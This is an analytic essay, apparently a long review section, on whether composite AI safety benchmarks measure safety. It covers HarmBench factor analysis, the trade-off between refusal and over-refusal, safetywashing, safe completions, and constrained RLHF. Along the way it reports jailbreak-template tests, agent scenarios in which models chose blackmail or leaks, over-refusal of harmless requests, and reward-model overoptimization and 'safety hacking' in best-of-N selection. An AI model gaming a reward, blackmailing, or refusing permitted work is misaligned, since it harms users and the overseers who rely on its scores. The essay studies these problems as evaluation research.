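| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the factor names are summaries, and two benchmarks seem oddly placed. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The three groups of benchmarks also match three types of scoring exactly. Given what Desai and colleagues found about judges, part of the separation may come from the scorers rather than the models. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help to settle this.

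The number of factors is uncertain too. In a second analysis, of the individual items, one criterion supported two factors rather than three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" as the reliable finding.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives evidence for a single trait in its analysis of MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts. The leading factor was about seven times as strong as the next, and the paper concludes that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is consistent with this. A test made up only of harmful requests may well measure one tendency. But MultiJail has no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the same tendency also makes models refuse those.

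*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One component explained 48.7% of the variance, but a check against random data did not support any factor, so the paper does not infer a general safety trait. A trade-off between two of the agent benchmarks, seen in a smaller group of models, also disappeared in the full group.

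### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal has stronger support. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes an item by answering it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks in their own group of 53 models.

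These correlations suggest how a model can improve on one part of a composite while getting worse on another. Suppose a developer makes a model more reluctant to answer anything that sounds dangerous. Its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each rise by 10 points, and its score on OR-Bench-Hard falls by 15. The average of the three rises by 1.7 points, although the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and may be worse.

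Such an average favours strict models. If the three abilities are put on a common scale and weighted equally, the published correlations and the variance formula for a weighted sum imply that the average has a correlation of about −0.32 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test. Models with higher averages therefore tend to do worse on that test, even though it adds to the average when a model answers harmless requests, because the other two tests both measure refusal, largely duplicate each other and together outweigh it.

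Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a composite is also harder to estimate when its parts oppose each other. They used 25 well-chosen items to predict how the full composite would rank models. For the average of these three benchmarks, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three parts pointed towards strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is more coherent and would measure strictness well, but it would be a bad measure of safety because it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests.

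Anyone building a composite therefore needs to aim for more than coherence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. Negative correlations also occur outside over-refusal benchmarks. Ability on AHB, which puts harmful requests into unusual writing styles, correlates with ability on TruthfulQA at −0.56.

All these correlations compare different models, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains one model to refuse more. A correlation of −0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard ability unexplained, so a model can be better than most on both sides of the trade-off. On FORTRESS, for example, o3 combined low risk with moderate over-refusal. The trade-off is a tendency among existing models that better training could weaken.

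### The audit of HELM Safety

HELM Safety contains four datasets that might all measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined whether that tendency is a single trait. They used results for 81 models and counted an answer as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect score. Even by this strict standard, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest had average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, too high for item-by-item analysis. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, had enough variation. HarmBench also accounts for most of the difference between models' HELM Safety scores.

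The release they used has 400 HarmBench items, of which 398 were usable. These are of three types:

- 199 standard items make a direct harmful request.
- 99 contextual items place the request inside a longer scenario.
- 100 copyright items ask for protected text.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several versions of item response theory to the rest, and compared how well each version predicted the hidden answers. They used log-loss, which penalises a version for giving a low probability to the actual answer, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts log-loss into the probability that a version typically gave to the actual answer.

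| Version | Traits | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parameters per item | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Equal discrimination for all items | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Two parameters and a floor | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| One trait per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One trait per area of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The floor is a minimum chance of passing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) explains that it represents guessing in multiple-choice tests. A lenient judge could have a similar effect in a refusal test.

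The fair comparison is between 0.258 and 0.322, because something seems to have gone wrong with the version that scored 0.470. That version includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so it should fit the estimation data at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted much worse. The remaining gap is smaller but consistent, since models with three traits did better than models with one in all five random splits of the data.

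Much of the gap appears to come from copyright. The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, not on whether it classifies a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. They say this does not establish two distinct qualities.

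Suppose two models each pass 300 of HarmBench's 400 items. The first declines every dangerous request but reproduces all the copyrighted texts, while the second withholds every copyrighted text but helps with a third of the dangerous requests. Their HarmBench scores would be identical, and HELM Safety would include the same score for both models in its average.

Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If one refusal trait explains all the answers, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass each item. Their chances differed on 13 of the 398 items. When the team estimated a separate ability for each item type and matched the models on those, only one item differed. Most of the apparent developer differences may therefore arise from merging different behaviours into one score. The same test found no such items between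 closed and open models, although closed models passed 78% of items on average and open ones 51%. The test compares models of equal ability on each item, so it does not measure differences in overall safety.

The developer comparison is the weaker part of the study. It covers 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company are not independent because they share training methods. The team also estimated the separate abilities from the same items it was testing, which could hide real differences between the companies. The study's results as a whole depend on two judge models and a strict pass mark, and they apply to HarmBench as HELM Safety uses it. They provide fairly strong evidence against a single trait, but not for any particular number of traits.

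### An index defined by its parts

The builder of a composite safety score can reply that it need not measure one trait. A price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, and people accept it even though bread and rent rise at different times. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up scores for five signs that need not correlate.

*Position* (2025), a paper that calls for tests designed specifically for AI, describes reflective and formative models of measurement. In a reflective model, an unobserved trait causes the results, as when a general tendency to refuse produces the answers to many harmful requests. In a formative model, the construct is the weighted sum of the results. Factor analysis can provide evidence against a reflective reading of a composite but not against a formative one, because the parts of a formative index need not correlate.

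The reply is good for most safety composites. Resistance to misuse, fairness and honesty are different qualities, and a buyer may want all three. On this reading, it is also fine in principle for a model to gain on HarmBench while losing on OR-Bench-Hard, just as a price index correctly stays flat when petrol prices rise and rents fall by an offsetting amount. The builder only has to show that the composite gives the right weight to each benchmark.

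But an index needs its own validation, and coverage matters more. If ten benchmarks all reflect one trait, a builder can drop one and the other nine will still measure that trait. If a price index leaves out rent, the price of bread does not make up for the omission. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) lists content validity as a useful check for a reflective measure and a mandatory one for a formative measure. A safety index with no test for loss of control therefore excludes loss of control from its definition of safety.

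The weights in a composite safety score need a justification from outside the score. Statisticians base the weights of a price index on what households spend. Safety weights could similarly be based on how often people make each kind of request and how much damage an answer does. Correlations between benchmarks cannot justify the weights because they do not measure harm.

Even if a composite is called an index, its validity still depends on whether each part properly measures its own quality. The price of bread in a price index is clearly a price, but a HarmBench score mixes refusal with the reproduction of memorised text. Stewart and colleagues accept that a blended score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. They object to using it to claim that one model is better than another in a particular respect.

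VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that reflective models of measurement usually assume a single underlying cause where there are several, and that formative models misdescribe how a constructed score relates to causes in the world. He adds that factor analysis is not an adequate test of either model. For safety scores, this means that a single strong factor, like the one in MultiJail, does not prove that a single mechanism is at work. It also means that an index could predict harm because of only one of its parts, in which case improving the others would not reduce harm.

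The formative reading also makes proxy substitution harder to notice. If several benchmarks should reflect one trait, a large gain on one and none on the others is a warning sign that the developer may have tuned for that test. In a formative index, a gain on one part is normal, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell whether the system became safer or just scored higher.

Both readings depend on whether scores predict behaviour in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that safety evaluation has "barely scratched the surface" of the validation that consequential claims require, and neither their study nor the HELM Safety audit compared scores with behaviour in use. A direct test would sample the same number of real conversations from each of several models already in service and have people count the harmful replies. If the composite predicted those counts better than its best single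 benchmark did, a buyer would have a reason to prefer the composite. Developers have most of the conversation records this test would need.

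## Refusal and general capability as stand-ins for safety

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses requests in a test. It stands in for harm that would happen later, outside the test, and often to people who never used the model. Builders of composite safety scores choose this proxy deliberately. General capability, the knowledge and reasoning a model uses in almost any task, affects the scores less noticeably, because more capable models do better on many tests labeled as safety tests.

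### From a refused prompt to a prevented harm

If N people send a model harmful requests, the number of harms that its refusals prevent is roughly

H = N · d · r · p · a

Here d is the chance that a full answer would have led to harm, and r is the chance that the model refuses the first time. Some people will then reword the request or keep talking, and p is the chance that the model still doesn't help them. They may also try a search engine or another model, and a is the chance that they find nothing useful there.

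A refusal benchmark estimates only r. The estimate is good only if the test requests resemble the ones people send and the judge can tell a refusal from a reply that apologizes and then helps.

In an invented example with 10,000 requests, d = 1%, r = 95%, p = 50% and a = 40%, the model refuses 9,500 times and prevents 19 harms. Its developer then trains it further on plainly harmful requests, so r rises to 98%, but the model becomes slightly easier to persuade and p falls to 45%. It now prevents fewer than 18 harms, a drop of about 7%. Anyone who watched only the refusal rate would mistake this change for an improvement.

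The other factors vary widely between types of request. For song lyrics, which HarmBench counts as harmful, *a* is close to zero because anybody can look them up. For a laboratory technique that few people know, *a* may be high, and a refusal matters much more. The formula also leaves out the harm refusals do, for example when a model declines to help someone defend a computer network.

A refusal can depend heavily on wording. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 forbidden requests. With one published jailbreak template, half of the models refused every request, but no model had a perfect average score across three templates.

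Refusing single prompts does predict some behaviour over longer tasks. The same team ran AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with software tools will carry out a harmful job over several steps. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with safety under the jailbreak templates, after adjusting for general knowledge. The plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the models came from only eight companies. Both tests also measure willingness to comply with a harmful request. AgentHarm scores barely correlated (0.13) with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where the harmful step is the model's own choice.

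These tasks have several steps, but they differ from a long conversation with a person who keeps pressuring the model. Most safety benchmarks cannot measure p because they stop after one exchange.

### The review of 210 benchmarks

The 2026 review that found 79% of safety benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates also shows that the usual tests cover little of this chain. The reviewers searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for papers that mention a benchmark together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read the benchmarks in batches and recorded which kinds of risk each one covers, how it treats probability and severity, and how it justifies its measurements. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second reviewer checked each record.

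By their count, 68% of the 210 benchmarks use single exchanges and 89% use a fixed set of prompts. About 81% cover only risks that people have already documented and understand. Two thirds lack an explicit statement of which risks they are meant to reveal. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, so in most of the others a crude insult and usable instructions for an attack can each count as one failure.

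The reviewers describe their counts as indications of trends. They stopped sampling when nothing new turned up, so the sample isn't random, and the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. The concentration on known risks is partly unavoidable, since people can't write test prompts for dangers they haven't thought of. The missing severity ratings are easier to fix. FORTRESS, for instance, already uses several questions to assess how much usable help each reply contains.

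### Correcting for how common requests are

The reviewers' formula weights unrefused requests by how common they are. They took refusal rates from a 2024 benchmark and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. In WildChat, self-harm accounts for 0.05% of messages, hate and toxicity for 0.14%, violence and extremism for 0.79%, and sexual content for 5.93%.

The current version of the review gives Claude 3 Haiku a refusal rate of 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. With these rates, the formula yields 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, or about 1 message in 87 and 1 in 830, which matches the published table. An earlier version had the two rates swapped, apparently because the columns were transposed. The swapped rates yield 0.0090 for sexual content, the source of the "1 in 110" figure, and 0.0015 for violence. Neither matched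 the results printed in that version.

The correction can reverse the order of two models. The next table adds up the results for all four types of request.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Refusal rate for sexual content | Unrefused requests among all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 82.6% | 1 in 86 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.4% | 68.8% | 1 in 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 1 in 73 |

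Claude 3 Opus has a much higher overall refusal rate than Llama 3 8B, but by this formula it would let through more of the requests people actually send. The overall rate also covers many types of request besides these four.

The corrected total may not be a better safety score. Sexual content makes up 86% to 93% of it for each of the three models, so it mostly measures how a model responds to requests for erotica. It accounts for frequency, which the original score left out, but not for severity. The formula also relies on models treating real messages as they treat test prompts, and the reviewers acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical.

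To include severity, the reviewers followed one type of failure all the way to a financial loss. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted text in about 0.6% of jailbreak attempts. They assumed a platform with 3.65 million messages a year, 1% of them jailbreaks for copyrighted text. About 0.2% of alleged infringements end up in court, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly loss of about $14,000. (The reviewers round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000.)

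The benchmark supplies only the first of these five numbers, and the others are rough. The 1% is the share of all messages that are jailbreaks on any subject, since nobody has a good figure for copyright alone. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards that dominate an expected loss. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that the reviewers report, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the yearly loss is closer to $180,000. The reviewers offer the calculation as an illustration, and it does illustrate that a platform can infer very little about its losses from a failure rate below 1% until somebody estimates the other four numbers.

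For some requests, refusal is the wrong thing to count. Flatly refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager, for example, would be a poor reply. The reviewers also built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in a mental-health crisis, and scored the replies on a scale for therapists. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each scored below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the reviewers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden of potential harm was 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT has 59% of teenage users and Claude 3%. That estimate is useful to a health agency deciding where to act first, but it would be a bad reason for a parent to prefer one chatbot to the other.

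### OpenAI's move to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed what it rewards in safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the earlier method as teaching the model to decide whether a request is harmful and then either refuse or fully comply. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and an algorithm strengthens the ones that earn more reward, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

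This made the reply depend on how innocent the request sounded. The OpenAI team asked o3, a model trained in this way, for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a slightly blunter version asked for the same information.

Under the new method, the reward for a reply is

reward = h · s

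where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A reply that follows OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and a mild one falls in between. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The team also changed the policy on illegal activity. A model may now give general information on a sensitive subject as long as the reply would not make a harmful act materially easier.

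The next table applies the formula to possible replies to a request that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General answer without dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Nearly full answer with a mild violation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
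| Full dangerous instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A model can no longer score well by refusing everything or by giving severely harmful replies, however helpful they are. But multiplying the two scores only limits how much a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. In the table, a mild violation scores higher than a careful refusal because it helps the user more. How much this matters depends on how strictly the safety grader marks borderline replies.

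In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions. An automated grader judged the replies to about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use.

In the controlled experiment, safe completions made the model safer on requests with an unclear purpose and left its safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the team thinks these extra failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 in safety on unclear requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies threatened moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, a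 difference in severity that a pass/fail rate would not show.

The helpfulness results warrant more caution. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. On that scale, a bare refusal scores lowest and a refusal with useful alternatives scores higher, so a model that has learned to add alternatives will score higher almost by definition.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provided a better check by comparing replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for the older method, and found the new replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe replies fell by a third. All of these tests are OpenAI's own, and an outside replication would strengthen the evidence considerably, but the grading scale cannot easily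 explain the human results.

The new target is closer to the harm than the old one because it concerns what a reply contains, but it is still a proxy. The graders look at one prompt and one final reply, so a person who collects a dangerous procedure in small, general pieces might never trigger a penalty. Safe completions improve the first answer, but the chance that the model withholds help over a longer conversation has to be tested separately.

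The change also makes older benchmarks harder to interpret. AIR-BENCH Live gives a partial answer half the credit of a refusal, so a model that switches from refusals to harmless general answers could lose up to half of its points without causing any more harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) would avoid most of this problem because it keeps the model's decision to refuse and changes only how the model refuses, so that the user gets an explanation and constructive alternatives. The refusal rate would not fall, though it also would not reflect the improvement.

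### Scores that follow general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how far safety benchmarks just measure how capable a model is. Safetywashing means presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. The paper's method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. Principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most, then gave each model one capability score. That score captured 70.8% of the variation.
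2. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

The table gives a selection, from the highest result for a language benchmark to the lowest.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
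| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing under attack | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
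| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA count as capability tests. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem. The computing power used to train a model predicted the scores about as well as the capability score did, so a company could raise its result on many of these benchmarks just by training a larger model.

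They treat correlations below 0.4 as low, but 26 models are too few to justify a sharp cutoff. A correlation of 0.4 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.7, and models from the same family are not fully independent. The results at the two ends of the table are much more reliable than those in the middle.

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a knowledge test, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It works well for comparing two calibration methods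 on one model, but differences in score between models mostly reflect how much each one knows.

BBQ is similarly divided. Some of its questions leave the answer open, while others supply it in the text, which makes them close to a reading test. Ren and colleagues found that capability correlated at −0.37 with results on the open questions and at 0.77 with results on the others. This probably helps explain why BBQ accuracy ranks models much as reasoning benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so readers of those reports may learn very little about bias.

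WMDP has the opposite problem. It tests dangerous knowledge and treats a lack of it as safety, so a strong negative correlation with general capability is built in. Ren and colleagues consider it a poor tool for safetywashing because larger models do worse on it. But it still measures capability, with the sign reversed, and a model with little knowledge of any kind can score well. It is more informative for comparing a single model before and after an attempt to remove the dangerous knowledge.

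A composite can hide its parts' dependence on capability. If a builder averages ETHICS and the biosecurity part of WMDP with equal weights, and the two are related only through capability, the average has a correlation of about −0.07 with capability. It would look independent of capability even though both parts correlate strongly with it, in opposite directions. A builder who wants to rule out safetywashing therefore has to check each benchmark as well as the total.

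### Later tests

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B. *Safety, or Just Capability?* re-examined part of the question in July 2026 with newer models. Its authors are independent researchers who planned some stages after seeing earlier results and call the whole analysis exploratory. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge.

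Capability had a correlation of 0.08 with safety under jailbreaks across 21 models, and 0.34 across a larger group of 41. The 2024 study had found values between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of jailbreak. This difference is a good reason not to quote the 2024 values as a fact about jailbreaks in general, though it doesn't prove that the relationship has reversed, because the tests and models differ. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44 in the smaller group and −0.16 in the larger, but the uncertainty is too great to say whether it really weakened.

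The team also found that the correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read records of an AI agent's actions and label them safe or unsafe. The main score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a main score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

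Weakness can also raise a model's safety score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest GPQA result. Some of that score may come from refusals and some from incompetence, and the number alone doesn't separate them. A more competent model that refused just as often would get a lower safety score.

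### When capability really does make a model safer

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about combining two medicines is safer with a model that can identify their interactions. A model that interprets instructions more accurately is less likely to delete the wrong files. If a larger model makes fewer such mistakes, its users are safer, whether or not the improvement came from a safety team.

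Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They write that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and follows capability closely, more capable models will probably improve on that property anyway. In that case, they advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth in capability will not solve. This is a sensible way to allocate research money, but a buyer has a different question. A composite that describes a product can fairly include reliability and truthfulness. But a company that cites the same composite as evidence of its safety work needs to show that the score rose more than it would have from capability gains alone.

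A model can improve on some safety qualities without reducing total risk. A larger model that gives better medical advice may also give better advice to someone making a weapon. A composite with several tests of truthfulness and none of dangerous knowledge would measure only the benefit.

The correlations also don't show whether capability improves safety. Companies that can afford the largest models can usually afford more safety researchers too, so safety could rise with capability without being caused by it. In the 2026 re-test, the correlations between capability and safety within individual companies varied in sign and were weak on average, at −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After the team adjusted for capability, the company that made a model accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in avoiding blackmail and leaks and more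 than half of those in resisting jailbreaks. The re-test included only a few models from each company, but the result suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

A low correlation is also weak evidence. A benchmark that scored models at random would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would measure nothing. Rank correlations also use only the order of the models, so they can't show how much safety improves as capability grows or whether the best model is safe enough. The correlation could be close to 1 even if every model failed about half the time.

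Comparing versions of one model gives a clearer answer. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, the two versions had the same architecture and training except for the safety method, so greater general capability is unlikely to explain the gain on unclear requests. The larger gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking could have come from the new method, greater capability or both. Publishers of composites nearly always compare finished models, like o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Usually only the developer can run a controlled comparison, because it requires a second version of the model that differs only in its safety training.

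## What happens when models are trained or selected on a combined score

Developers can use a combined score to train a model or to select among its replies. Training changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In selection, the model stays the same but writes several replies to each message, and the user sees only the one with the best score. Both put far more pressure on a score than a published ranking does, so they are good places to look for proxy substitution. Most experiments so far use small open models, and many measure the quality of medical or scientific answers, so their results apply to safety composites only by analogy.

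### Weights, constraints and rubrics

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward in training, usually minus a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the original model's.

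When a model is trained on several criteria, the simplest reward is a weighted sum, the formula most composite scores use. The model learns whatever raises the sum most easily, as in the effort example.

Alternatively, one criterion can be a constraint. The algorithm maximises a reward r while keeping a cost c, such as harmfulness, at or below a limit d. In practice it maximises

r − λ(c − d)

where λ is a weight that changes during training. It rises while the model is over the limit and falls once the model is within it. The model learns to stay within the limit and gains little by being safer than that.

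A rubric is a list of requirements for the reply to one particular prompt, such as telling a parent when to call an ambulance. A judge model marks each requirement as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weighted share of requirements met, so it works like a composite score for a single reply. Training on this reward teaches a model to write replies that the judge will mark as meeting the requirements.

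### Turning points in combined rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed in 2022 that optimising a single reward model too far can lower true quality. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied two rewards by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward compared the wording with the line a person had written, and the other checked whether the two lines had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, the team averaged several other measures of wording and variety, because human ratings would have been too expensive.

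When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a model on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell. They call the reward value where quality peaked the "proxy point". They then fitted a surface showing quality as a function of both rewards. Quality on this surface peaked at different reward values from the two proxy points, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. A developer who finds a sensible limit for each reward separately may therefore have the wrong limits for the combination. The evidence comes from one pair of rewards on one small model, and the combined peak was estimated from the fitted surface rather than observed in a training run.

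Fixed weights cannot solve this problem, because training keeps raising the sum after one reward has passed its turning point. The best weights also depend on how long training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues instead used the turning points as constraints. In one version, the model had to bring both rewards exactly to their targets while staying as close as possible to the original model. A looser version only required each reward to reach its target, so one reward could exceed its target as training improved the other.

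The team reports that keeping the rewards within their useful range improved quality. However, finding that range requires measuring true quality repeatedly, either across many training runs or during a search within a single run. A developer who could measure true safety that often would have little need for the proxies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single reward model based on a language model. It repeated the search several times and used the most conservative turning point, which is sensible when the estimates vary.

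### Safety as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated safety as a constraint. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asked how to become a serial killer, a full answer would rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher on harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A cost above zero meant that a reply was harmful.

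Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a harm score of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not readily enforce that, so they constrained the average score instead. Human evaluators found that three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, both more helpful and less harmful. Dai and colleagues also report that the method balanced the two goals better than giving them fixed weights did.

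Limiting the average harm score keeps helpfulness from offsetting harm in the total score, but it lets harmless replies to some users offset harmful replies to others. If nine replies have a harm score of −1 and the tenth has a score of +5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is harmful.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) returned to a weighted sum. A language model checked each reply against short statements, for example that a refusal contains an apology or that it sounds judgmental. OpenAI weighted the results and added them to a reward for helpfulness. This let the company describe the refusal it wanted in some detail, as it could with a rubric.

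Later work has mostly tried to make the safety constraint stricter or easier to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF cannot formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost when choosing among its replies. All these methods still rely on a learned measure of harm, so a harmful reply can pass if this measure scores it as safe.

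### Choosing the best of N replies

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what selection does with such mistakes. Their procedure draws N replies to one prompt, discards those that a safety classifier rejects, and returns the remaining reply with the highest reward. It treats safety as a floor and the reward as the score to maximise. The paper's simplest example divides the replies into three groups:

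- Group A contains safe replies that the classifier accepts.
- Group B contains unsafe replies that the classifier accepts by mistake.
- Group C contains unsafe replies that the classifier correctly rejects.

"Safety hacking" occurs when the procedure returns a reply from group B. With more candidates, a reply needs a higher reward to win, so the outcome depends on which group has more replies with extremely high rewards. If group B has more of these, adding candidates makes an unsafe choice more likely, even when group B is tiny.

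In the example, 39% of replies are in group A, 1% in B and 60% in C. Rewards in group A average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those in group B average 0.2, but the reward model scores them so erratically that their standard deviation is 1.0. Among replies with a reward above 1.2, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by more than five to one, but above 1.6, unsafe ones outnumber safe ones by about 65 to one. In 8,192 draws, we should expect between six and seven replies from group B above 1.6, while the chance of getting any from group A is one in ten.

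The rate of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among accepted replies kept the rate near its starting level, so the increase came from maximising the reward. Wachi and colleagues also prove that this can happen even when a classifier's average error is arbitrarily small. If one reply in a thousand is in group B and has a higher reward than every safe reply, a few thousand candidates make an unsafe choice nearly certain.

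The effect was much smaller with real language models. The team collected 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to each of 893 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, and tested the procedure on 714 of the prompts. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to filter the replies, the reward model from Safe RLHF to rank them, and the HarmBench classifier's labels as the ground truth for which were unsafe.

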